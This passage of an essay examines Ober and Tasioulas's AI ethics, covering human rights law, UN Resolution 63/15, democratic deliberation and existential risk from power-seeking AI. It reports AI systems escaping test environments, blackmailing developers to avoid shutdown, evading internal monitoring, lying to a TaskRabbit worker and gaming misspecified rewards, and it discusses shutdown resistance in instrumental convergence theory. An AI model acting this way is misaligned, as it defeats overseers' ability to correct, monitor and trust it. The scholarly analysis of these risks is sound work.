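On this view, rights are essential because they protect each person separately, which is the protection the victim in the arena needed. They are incomplete because people owe one another more than respect for their rights. A care home's robots might never neglect, injure or spy on the residents, and so respect all their rights, yet families would still want someone patient and kind.

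Ober and Tasioulas use this argument against the European Union, whose AI Act makes threats to human rights a main test of how risky a system is. They borrow the legal scholar Anu Bradford's classification of regulation as state-driven in China, market-driven in the United States and rights-driven in the EU. They think China gives too much power to the state and the United States too much weight to wealth, while the EU exaggerates the importance of rights, which are only one kind of moral consideration.

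The EU could reply that rights are useful in law because they are limited. A court can decide whether a company discriminated against an applicant, but it would struggle to decide whether a chatbot is good for civility. A government free to pursue the common good might also use that freedom against unpopular people. Ober and Tasioulas guard against this by defining the common good to include every citizen, but officials would still have to interpret the definition. These problems are a reason to keep rights as a firm minimum and leave the other values to ordinary politics, which is roughly what Ober and Tasioulas conclude.

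### The right to a human decision

Ober and Tasioulas make one specific proposal for global regulation, a new right to a human decision. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, set out the legal argument for this right in a 2023 paper, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law*. Ober and Tasioulas cite the paper and supply a moral foundation for the right.

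The right to a human decision covers decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as whether to hire her, lend her money, admit her to a university or send her to prison. It would bar AI systems from making some of these decisions. AI systems could make the others, but the person affected could either opt out beforehand and have a human decide, or appeal to a human afterwards. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed letting people opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate".

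Criminal sentencing is a good test because there is a serious case for using machines. Ober and Tasioulas cite estimates that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the rule of law, and that 30 million cases await trial in India and 100 million in Brazil. An AI judge would be cheap, fast and tireless, and might treat similar cases more consistently than human judges do.

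Ober and Tasioulas doubt some of these benefits. They also worry that if machines took over the courts, human lawyers would lose the practice that develops good judgement, and with it the ability to check the machines. But these objections would weaken as the technology improved, so Ober and Tasioulas place more weight on three things a defendant can want besides the correct sentence.

One argument for human judges is that a defendant can want an explanation that gives the real cause of the decision. Lex Machina, for example, predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, but partly from the names of the judge and the parties and the sum at stake. A sentence reached that way might be right without being justified. The defendant can also want somebody to answer for the decision. The officials who bought an AI judge would be accountable for buying it, but nobody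 would have considered this defendant and decided to imprison him. The last argument is from solidarity. When a judge shows mercy to a man who was abused as a child, she may be thinking that she could have turned out the same way. A machine might pass the same sentence, but it could not truthfully have had that thought, because it was never a child.

The demand for an explanation is the weakest of these, since human judges also give reasons other than their real ones, and a future machine might be easier to inspect than a person. Ober and Tasioulas allow for this, but say that even a conscious machine capable of autonomous choice would lack solidarity with the defendant. That claim will persuade people who think mercy partly expresses fellow feeling. But a defendant facing a judge with no sympathy for people like him may prefer an impartial outsider.

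Delay is a bigger practical problem. A prisoner in a badly overloaded system might wait three years for a human judge but only three minutes for a machine. An outright ban on machine judges would make him wait. A right to opt out would give him a choice, but hardly a free one. Unless the state also pays for more judges, poor defendants would probably end up with the machine, while those on bail could wait for a human judge.

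Cancer diagnosis is different, although the definition seems to cover it because having a tumour greatly affects a person's basic interests. Whether she has one doesn't depend on what anyone thinks she deserves, and the program that looks for it has no authority over her. If the program finds 95 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans and radiologists find 90, patients who insist on a radiologist alone are more likely to have a cancer missed. It makes more sense for a radiologist to read the scans as well, because she may spot some of the remaining five. For most patients, human understanding matters later, when a doctor tells them the result and helps them choose a treatment.

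The two cases suggest that the right should apply when somebody decides what a person is owed or must suffer, but not when somebody establishes a fact about her. This fits the examples in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, which include deciding who gets medical treatment first but not diagnosing who is ill. Establishing a fact can also involve a value judgement, however. Someone has to choose how suspicious a shadow must look before the program reports it, and a lower threshold might find ten more cancers in 10,000 people screened while sending 300 healthy people for biopsies. Because this choice is made once for everybody, no patient can opt out of it or usefully appeal against it.

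Ober and Tasioulas do not claim to have proved that the right exists or to have fixed its boundaries. They expect countries to specify it differently and do not rule out AI judges in every case. Shany has since proposed a wider set of new rights in a white paper written as an Accelerator Fellow in 2024–2025, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany publishes white paper on an International AI Bill*. He worries there about overloading existing norms, which states wrote for other purposes. He also thinks existing law cannot fully capture AI's peculiarities, such as its opacity and its "lack of humanity".

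Letting AI decide to kill is perhaps the strongest candidate for an outright ban. In *HRC63*, a speech he gave as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Türk (2026) said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. He added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too, and he joined calls to prohibit weapons that can take lives without human involvement. A right to have a human review the decision would not help the people killed, and for the same reason it can do little to prevent any catastrophe.

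### Resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026, the 47-member UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany described it as the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights. Earlier resolutions, beginning in 2019, had covered AI along with other digital technologies. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored Resolution 63/15. By coincidence, the institute had held its first summit on AI and human rights in Oxford on 5 October.

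The resolution has a preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. In the preamble, the council recognises that AI can improve health, education, research and access to information. It also lists dangers, including discrimination, loss of privacy, restrictions on expression and political participation, violence, poor working conditions and environmental damage. It asks for "meaningful human oversight", effective remedies for people whose rights are harmed, and assessments of how AI systems affect human rights. In the operative paragraphs, the council affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules.

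La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, describes the text in stronger terms, saying that a human must control every decision involving AI. If the council meant that literally, it went further than Ober and Tasioulas, whose qualified right would allow a machine to make many decisions subject to appeal. "Meaningful human oversight" is a looser standard. A hospital could meet it by auditing a diagnostic program every month, without anybody checking each scan.

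Shany judged the resolution "a welcome development" that "falls short in several ways". The council's resolutions do not bind states, but they can influence treaties, national laws and the work of UN officials. La Télé reports that the UN human rights office must produce a report within a year and that the council will discuss AI again in June 2027.

The harms that Shany lists from the preamble do not include extinction or loss of control, even though Türk had raised both with the same council a month earlier. He said that he shared the concerns of people in the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", which Reuters reported under the headline *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He called AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "too powerful". Türk did not name a system,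 but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment in July.

Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety, red lines agreed by the countries that host or supply AI companies, and independent verification. In the same passage he raised jobs, democracy and the environment, and said human rights offered a way through all of these issues. He saw no need to choose between rights and existential risk.

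### Can rights deal with catastrophe?

Human rights law already gives states a duty to prevent deaths as well as a duty not to cause them. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane might explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum. The authorities took no effective action, and an explosion two years later killed 39 people. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* that Turkey had violated the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in its 2018 guidance on the right to life, which Shany helped to draft. It says that states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies.

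Applied to AI, this duty would require a government to act if it had good reason to believe that a company's system could help terrorists make a virus. The duty would apply even if the government did not intend the harm and no one had yet been hurt. Human rights lawyers call the standard due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to find and reduce a danger. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes a June 2026 report from Türk's office that centres on due diligence and applies it to the whole life of an AI system, from development onwards.

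Due diligence is harder to apply to loss of control because people disagree about whether the danger is foreseeable at all, whereas the Istanbul experts could measure the methane. A government would have a duty to act if it accepted the warnings of some prominent computer scientists, but might think it had none if it sided with the sceptics.

The other difficulty is that rights belong to individuals, whereas an existential risk threatens everyone at once. Courts have already faced this problem with climate change. Four elderly Swiss women and an association they belonged to complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about global warming. In 2024 the court rejected the women's individual complaints, partly because almost anybody could claim to suffer from climate change, but it let the association sue on its members' behalf and ruled in its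 favor. Judges can therefore adapt rights to a shared danger, but they had to change the rules about who may complain.

The problem extends beyond legal procedure. Suppose a factory emits a pollutant that gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 8,000 people will almost certainly die. Now suppose a company trains an AI system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is again 8,000, but either everyone will die or, far more likely, nobody will. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so someone who considers only what each person can claim for herself will see no difference between them. That person may not object to either, because a rule against every one-in-a-million risk would prohibit ordinary driving and flying.

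Tasioulas could respond by adding up the lives at stake. This would be consistent with his objection to the arena, where trivial pleasures outweighed a death, because here each claim in the sum is a claim to life. But the sum would be the same for the factory and the AI system, so it does not explain why the end of humanity might be worse than 8,000 scattered deaths. His idea of the common good explains this better. The community must survive for anyone to flourish in it, and its members share the good of its survival even if none of them has an individual right against so small a risk. His pluralism therefore gives him a reason to fear extinction that rights alone might not.

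None of this is necessary if the risk is large. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, generally treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. If advanced AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone over the next decade, each person's risk would average about one in a thousand per year, ten times that limit. Anyone could then object on their own behalf, without adding up lives or mentioning future generations. Whether rights are adequate to the danger therefore depends a good deal on the size of the risk.

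### Why the public should decide

Tasioulas thinks that most choices about AI require someone to compare values, and that technical training does not make anyone better at this. For example, even if experts agreed that a new medical system would save 5,000 lives a year and carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, they would not have shown that a country ought to use it.

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas argue that regulating AI means deciding which values are at stake, what they require in the circumstances and how to balance them when they conflict, for example when more safety means less efficiency or fairness. Because there is "no class of experts" on such questions, they argue, regulation is legitimate only if an informed and engaged public deliberates about it and decides. Experts should help the public do this without taking over. In *Embedding philosophy in the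 ethics of AI*, a University of Oxford interview, Tasioulas says that companies, universities and governments have a duty to explain the technical facts and then let people judge what kind of AI to develop. He says he would spend unlimited funding on digital literacy and public engagement.

The conclusion does not follow from the lack of experts on values alone, because the majority are not experts either. The argument works better as a claim about authority. No group can show that its moral judgement is superior, so none has good grounds to impose it on the rest, and voting at least treats people as equals.

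Ober and Tasioulas also think large groups often reach better decisions. They follow Aristotle in comparing a crowd of citizens to a pot-luck dinner, which can be better than one cook's meal because everyone brings something different. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a related theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. If the public got its information about AI from a few companies' chatbots, people's votes might be neither independent nor more likely to be right than wrong.

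Tasioulas is aware of this danger, and he wants something more demanding than an opinion poll or an ordinary election. His model, like Ober's, is ancient Athens, where a council of 500 citizens chosen by lottery prepared business for an assembly that met 40 times a year. Between 6,000 and 8,000 people attended each meeting, out of some 30,000 adult male citizens. The same proportion of British voters today would be about ten million. Ober and Tasioulas suggest that AI could help such a system work at that scale by selecting a representative council, giving its members expert information in a form each can follow, and measuring how a much larger assembly responds to proposals. They cite experiments with digital participation in Taiwan as a sign of what is possible.

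Ober and Tasioulas see participation as a remedy for technocracy, or rule by experts. When judges, central bankers and officials take decisions away from voters, they argue, people turn to strongmen who claim to speak for them, and the experts then become even more reluctant to let voters decide. AI could make this worse. Whoever controls a system that summarises the evidence for ten million citizens can influence them all at once, and Ober and Tasioulas concede that an elite might capture it. They want responsible people to monitor such a system. Those monitors would need technical skill, however, so the public would have to trust a new set of experts.

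### Bletchley and the case against "safety"

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Within a week Tasioulas published a response in *The Conversation* with Hélène Landemore and Nigel Shadbolt, who had both spoken at the institute's launch. Their title called the summit's declaration "a good start" but said ordinary people needed a say, "not just elites".

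The following year, Ober and Tasioulas repeated the complaint that large technology companies were heavily represented at Bletchley, alongside governments, while the wider public was not. They thought the best symbol of this exclusion was an interview in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, questioned the billionaire Elon Musk and the two politely avoided sharp disagreement. They also criticised the safety framing itself, which treats avoiding danger as the main purpose of AI regulation.

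Ober and Tasioulas think safety is too narrow a purpose for the Bletchley summit. Safety usually means protecting people from death and injury, and a regulator who concentrates on it may neglect privacy, discrimination, free speech and dignified work. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants safety to be the whole of AI policy, but it is less fair to a single summit. Air safety officials do not deal with airline monopolies or the treatment of cabin crew, because other officials and laws cover those issues. Ober and Tasioulas also admit that the Bletchley declaration covered human rights and the UN's development goals.

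They also object that the framing distracts people from asking what AI is for. They say there is no reason to build AI systems unless these achieve some significant human good, and that nobody can judge how much the risks matter without weighing them against the benefits. The first claim is a strong argument for caution, since it puts the burden of proof on the companies. The second is in tension with their view of rights. In the arena example, Tasioulas would not let the crowd's enjoyment count against the victim's life at all. If a company exposes people to a serious risk of death without their consent, he should be equally reluctant to let benefits to its customers settle the matter. Some weighing is unavoidable for small risks, such as those from road traffic, but for large ones a believer in rights should want a safety limit that comes before any discussion of benefits.

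Ober and Tasioulas's third complaint is that talk of safety makes political choices look technical. Everyone agrees on what a toaster is for, so engineers only have to work out how to keep it from catching fire. If governments treat AI the same way, they may let experts decide which goals to pursue. They are right that this can happen. A company that declares a model safe has judged both how dangerous the model is and how much danger is acceptable, and only the first judgment is one for its engineers.

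They concede that "safety" was a useful slogan, because hardly anybody could oppose it and it may have helped persuade China to take part, which they regard as one of the summit's biggest achievements. They also note that the organisers of the next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, had "quietly dropped" the word from the title. The leaders at Seoul still issued a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". France then called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

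The new titles did not bring the change Tasioulas wanted. He was among the critics who called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. A government that replaces safety with economic growth still has too narrow a goal. The next summit will be in Geneva in June 2027, and Switzerland wants to make risks central to it, according to another headline on La Télé's site.

### Expertise, secrecy and speed

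Some questions about dangerous AI are factual and require expertise. Most citizens could not judge, even after a weekend of briefings, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or whether a monitoring system would notice an AI agent hiding its actions. The details may also have to stay secret, because a public account of how a model helped design a weapon would be useful to anyone who wanted one. An escaped AI system could do damage within hours, while a citizens' assembly usually takes months.

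Democracies have dealt with similar problems before. Voters rely on inspectors to check nuclear reactors, and their representatives can pass a law on how much risk is tolerable, appoint the inspectors who enforce it and dismiss a minister who ignores those inspectors. Elected committees can hear secret evidence. An official can have the power to shut a system down at once and a duty to justify the decision afterwards. These arrangements are compatible with what Ober and Tasioulas say about experts assisting the public, though their picture of a huge deliberating assembly gives little idea of how such arrangements would work.

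This division of labour works least well when the experts disagree. If one group puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in 100,000, inspectors cannot simply apply a legal limit of one in 10,000. They must decide whether to believe the more worried group, take an average or wait for better evidence, and each choice reflects a view about how cautious to be. Tasioulas's argument therefore also applies to the part of the work that seemed purely technical.

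### If the public wants more caution

Ober and Tasioulas conclude that the worry about existential risk is "seriously over-hyped" compared with more immediate problems. Their own theory of democracy leaves it uncertain whether that judgement should guide policy. The likelihood of a catastrophe may be a question for experts, but how much a society should give up to avoid one is a value judgement, over which, on their view, philosophers have no special authority.

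The public may well be more cautious than they are. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a survey of Americans titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Türk told the Human Rights Council that people were rejecting AI and even refusing to use it, and that governments and companies should listen. These attitudes do not show that most people fear extinction, since a person can want slower development because of her job, her children's schooling or the price of electricity. A survey is also not the informed deliberation that Tasioulas has in mind. But if a government gave citizens real control over AI, they might ask for more safety regulation than the summits have produced.

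Democratic control within one country would also leave out most of the people at risk. If American voters accepted the risks of a powerful AI system, people in Kenya would share those risks without having had a vote. Ober and Tasioulas generally want decisions made as locally as possible, but they accept international rules where a threat endangers the material conditions of life and no state can deal with it alone. They have in mind climate change and some regulation of AI. An AI system that could escape human control would clearly meet both conditions. In the Oxford interview, Tasioulas says much of the future depends on whether democracies can agree with countries such as China on minimal global safeguards against "the worst kind of horrors".

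## Could AI escape human control? The factual and conceptual premises

Citizens deciding how cautious to be about AI would need some idea of how likely people are to lose control of it. Tasioulas's fullest known discussion of that danger takes up about a page of *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, in the section "Beyond the Rhetoric of Safety". He and Josiah Ober signed the paper as individuals. The institute supported their work on it but appears never to have adopted their conclusion.

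### The argument of 2024

Ober and Tasioulas are answering an objection to their complaint about the safety framing. If AI might destroy humanity, the objector asks, isn't that reason enough to put safety first? Their answer has eight steps:

1. Terrorists, authoritarian governments and others could use AI maliciously, and this is a serious threat.
2. An AI system might also destroy humanity without any human ill will, by pursuing an innocuous goal in some eccentric way or by pursuing goals of its own. Nobody should totally discount this possibility.
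3. The fear of losing control rests on contestable forecasts of how AI will develop, and how soon.
4. It also rests on a contestable idea of AGI, because a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities would hardly be so morally obtuse as to kill everyone in order to make paper clips.
5. The weight people give to existential risk often depends on utilitarianism, which is a deeply problematic theory.
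6. Longtermists make the further questionable assumption that people who may live thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today.
7. A true AGI would very probably have moral status, so it is wrong to think of it as a tool to control.
8. AI poses other problems that are more concrete and imminent, including injustice and damage to democracy, work and human relationships.

They conclude that the worry about existential risk "cannot be dismissed" but is "seriously over-hyped" relative to the problems in step 8.

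Only steps 3 and 4 bear on how likely people are to lose control. Steps 5 and 6 are about ethics, and step 7 is about how to treat machines. Step 1 also weakens the conclusion somewhat. Ober and Tasioulas direct their doubts about forecasts and paper clips at machines that act on their own, but their conclusion is about existential risk in general, which includes the malicious use they have just called serious.

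A forecast can be contestable without being improbable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the case for worry. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070: (1) powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

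Each of the six claims is contestable, but a person who doubts all of them can still have good reason to act on the argument. Someone who gives each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are should put the chance that all six are true at about 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent for each claim, it is 26 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even the lower figure would amount to a risk of death of about one in 2,800 a year between now and 2070, more than three times what Britain's safety regulator generally lets an industry impose on the public.

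Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reach the more modest conclusion that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence. They reason that engineers might be able to build a system with a decisive advantage over people, that people might be unable to control it, and that its intelligence would not guarantee goals that fit human values. They add that many goals lead to the same harmful subgoals. Ober and Tasioulas can accept this conclusion, since they refuse to rule out the danger. But to show that the worry is over-hyped, they need a reason to think the danger is less likely than worried people suppose.

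### Forecasts and the evidence of 2026

In 2022 Tasioulas wrote that there was serious doubt whether AGI would emerge "within any realistically foreseeable time frame". This was one reason he concentrated on narrow AI, systems that perform limited tasks such as recognising faces. Two years later he and Ober still treated the prospect of AGI as contested. They cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 1 per cent to GDP over ten years.

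AI has since improved so quickly that the doubt about timing looks dated. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which people could solve every problem and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, and 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

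Progress is uneven, however. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents could complete, unaided, about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A system with gaps like these is not yet AGI by a strict definition.

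People could lose control of AI before it matches them at everything. A system that was poor at comforting the sick might still be better than any human at hacking, persuasion and planning. Vold and Harris discuss the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of recursive self-improvement that ends in superintelligence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described this cycle as starting with a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Vold and Harris point out that a much narrower system might start it, if it were good enough at improving AI.

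They also describe what might prevent an explosion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that every form of intelligence meets a "wall-of-complexity", because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a system might run short of resources, or might have no inclination to improve itself because each improvement brought less benefit than the last. OpenAI's figures cannot show which view is right, because they measure how much research agents can do now, not how much that research will improve the next agents.

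The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official summary of the evidence. It drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Carina Prunkl is also a researcher at the Institute for Ethics in AI. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the experts thought that progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate. They treated loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They thought this might happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

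This supports Ober and Tasioulas's claim that the forecasts are contestable, but it doesn't justify giving the danger less attention. If progress might plateau or accelerate, a government that prepares only for a plateau is gambling, and it may have little time to change course if progress accelerates.

Evidence about existing models is more reassuring, but the reasons for reassurance may not last. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page report on catastrophic risk. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of very low.

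METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic did not adequately support an earlier claim that the risk from models that automate research and development was very low.

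Another METR review that October covered OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers had tested the system for three weeks and found several ways an agent could evade it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. AI agents have also escaped test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, though they caused nothing close to existential harm.

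If today's models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to be dangerous, then each improvement removes some of that protection. Ober and Tasioulas had a stronger case in 2024, when existing systems were far from anything that might escape control. They could still be right that the danger is small, but their argument would now need to rely more on safeguards or on the models' own dispositions.

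The best evidence for step 3 comes from the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and read the 81 that met their criteria. They found many bold and poorly supported claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Some writers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality.

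This is a fair complaint about a weak literature, but its average quality is a poor guide to its best arguments. Bareis and his colleagues also excluded most books and informal reports, where people who worry about AI have made much of their case, and they ran their search in September 2024, before most of the recent progress. The review is sometimes careless about who believes what. It counts the investor Marc Andreessen among the proponents of existential risk, although he has campaigned against such fears.

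### Would a true AGI make paper clips?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paper-clip example in 2003. In it, somebody gives a very capable machine the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine turns everything it can reach, people included, into paper clips or equipment for making them.

Ober and Tasioulas ask whether a machine that could replicate the full range of human thinking would really be so "utterly morally obtuse". In an endnote to his 2022 essay, Tasioulas had called Russell's idea of intelligence impoverished because a machine that annihilated humanity for the sake of paper clips could qualify as superintelligent. Such a machine would have what Aristotle called cleverness, but no practical wisdom.

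But even if everyone agreed to reserve the name AGI for machines with sound moral judgement, a company could still build a system that outperformed people at science, strategy and hacking but lacked that judgement. It would be just as dangerous even though it wouldn't count as AGI.

The word "obtuse" is also misleading, because it suggests that the machine would fail to understand something. A fraudster who targets lonely widows may understand loneliness and trust very well. Similarly, a machine could grasp every moral objection to killing people and have no motive to act on any of them. Ober and Tasioulas might reply that nobody fully understands that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat reluctant to do it. Many philosophers accept a view like this about people. But a stronger motive can outweigh a slight reluctance, as when people break promises despite feeling reluctant to do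 so.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best score for its side. If a programmer reverses the signs of the scores, the same program will use the same skill to try to lose.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this separation of intelligence and values is unrealistic. Decision theorists represent an agent's knowledge and values as independent variables, but the two did not evolve independently in living things. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values are part of its intelligence from the start. This is a good reason to doubt that just any goal could be added to a highly intelligent system after it is built. It offers less reassurance about which values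 the system would have. Humans evolved both affection for their children and a talent for war. AI systems acquire their dispositions in training, and if the training rewards the wrong things, their values and intelligence may develop together and still be bad for people.

Another reply starts from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values, since both could discover them. A sufficiently intelligent machine would then work out that killing everyone is wrong. But *Against Coercion* acknowledges that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine that had discovered the moral truth would also follow it even if its designers disliked what it found.

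The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Someone could accept it and still think that the AI systems people build will nearly always have decent values, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. This is probably the best way to defend step 4, and some evidence supports it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, an example taken from Russell. The model refused and said that its purpose would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm. *SciFi-Benchmark (2025)*, which compares AI models' decisions with those of machines in science fiction, also claims that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence,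 and that this makes the paper-clip story unlikely.

Such results are evidence against the idea that a machine would misread a simple instruction that any child would understand. They are weaker evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to finish. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes how an AI system lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines. The lie was trivial, but the system told it even though almost any language model can explain why it is wrong to deceive people.

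Step 4 also conflicts with an argument Ober and Tasioulas make earlier in the same paper. They argue that human morality is rooted in human nature, so it is hard to see how any being without our nature could be "appropriately either subject or attuned" to it. They mention the Olympian gods, whose behaviour is often grotesque by human standards. If this argument is right, nobody should expect an AGI to spare humanity out of moral sensitivity.

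They could try to reconcile the two passages by saying that only a being with a human nature could have the full range of human abilities. A true AGI would then share our morality, but it might be impossible to build one from computer chips. The powerful systems that companies did build would be more like the gods.

Step 2 mentions machines that misapply our goals and machines that pursue their own, but the paper-clip example leaves out the second kind. If an AGI had moral status, as step 7 suggests, and people treated it as a slave, it might resist them without being morally obtuse.

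### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect machines with different bad values to pursue some of the same goals, rather than go in thousands of mostly harmless directions. It holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. One is staying switched on, as in Russell's coffee example. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer or count grains of sand will also do better if it keeps that goal and has more money, energy, computing power and information. Since these resources are all forms of power, people who accept the thesis expect many different machines to seek power.

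In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put this on a mathematical footing. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward for each state it visits and cares somewhat less about later rewards than earlier ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents the same research programme, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

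Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get by acting as well as possible from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

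Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and move to one of nine other states, where it remains. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The reward for switching off averages 0.5, while the best of the other nine rewards averages 0.9. These averages are also the power of the two positions, because the terms in γ cancel. Staying on is the best choice for nine out of ten agents with random rewards.

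Turner and colleagues proved this kind of result for a large class of environments. Roughly, if the options available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Because being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one option, most arrangements of rewards favour staying on. The researchers conjectured that agents that give enough weight to the future would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

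The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward function, which no real AI system does. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. A more serious limitation is that the theorems establish how many arrangements of rewards favour an action, but not how likely a company's training is to produce any of them.

### Thorstad's criticism

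David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt University philosopher then visiting the Institute for Ethics in AI, gave a seminar there on this argument on 16 June 2026. The institute listed it as "Instrumental convergence and power-seeking", the title of a paper he had dated nine days earlier. He had already criticised power-seeking theorems in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024).

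Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He thinks that the case for existential risk needs the strongest claim, and that its defenders have mostly argued for the weakest. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

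For the same reason, Thorstad thinks that slight misalignment is not evidence of a coming catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but it would not conquer the world to make them drink it. Researchers have many examples of systems that learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad says that many of these cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes near the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would require.

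He makes three objections to the theorems. The simplest is that resisting shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent might resist shutdown to keep saving whales. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and a benevolent agent would want that too.

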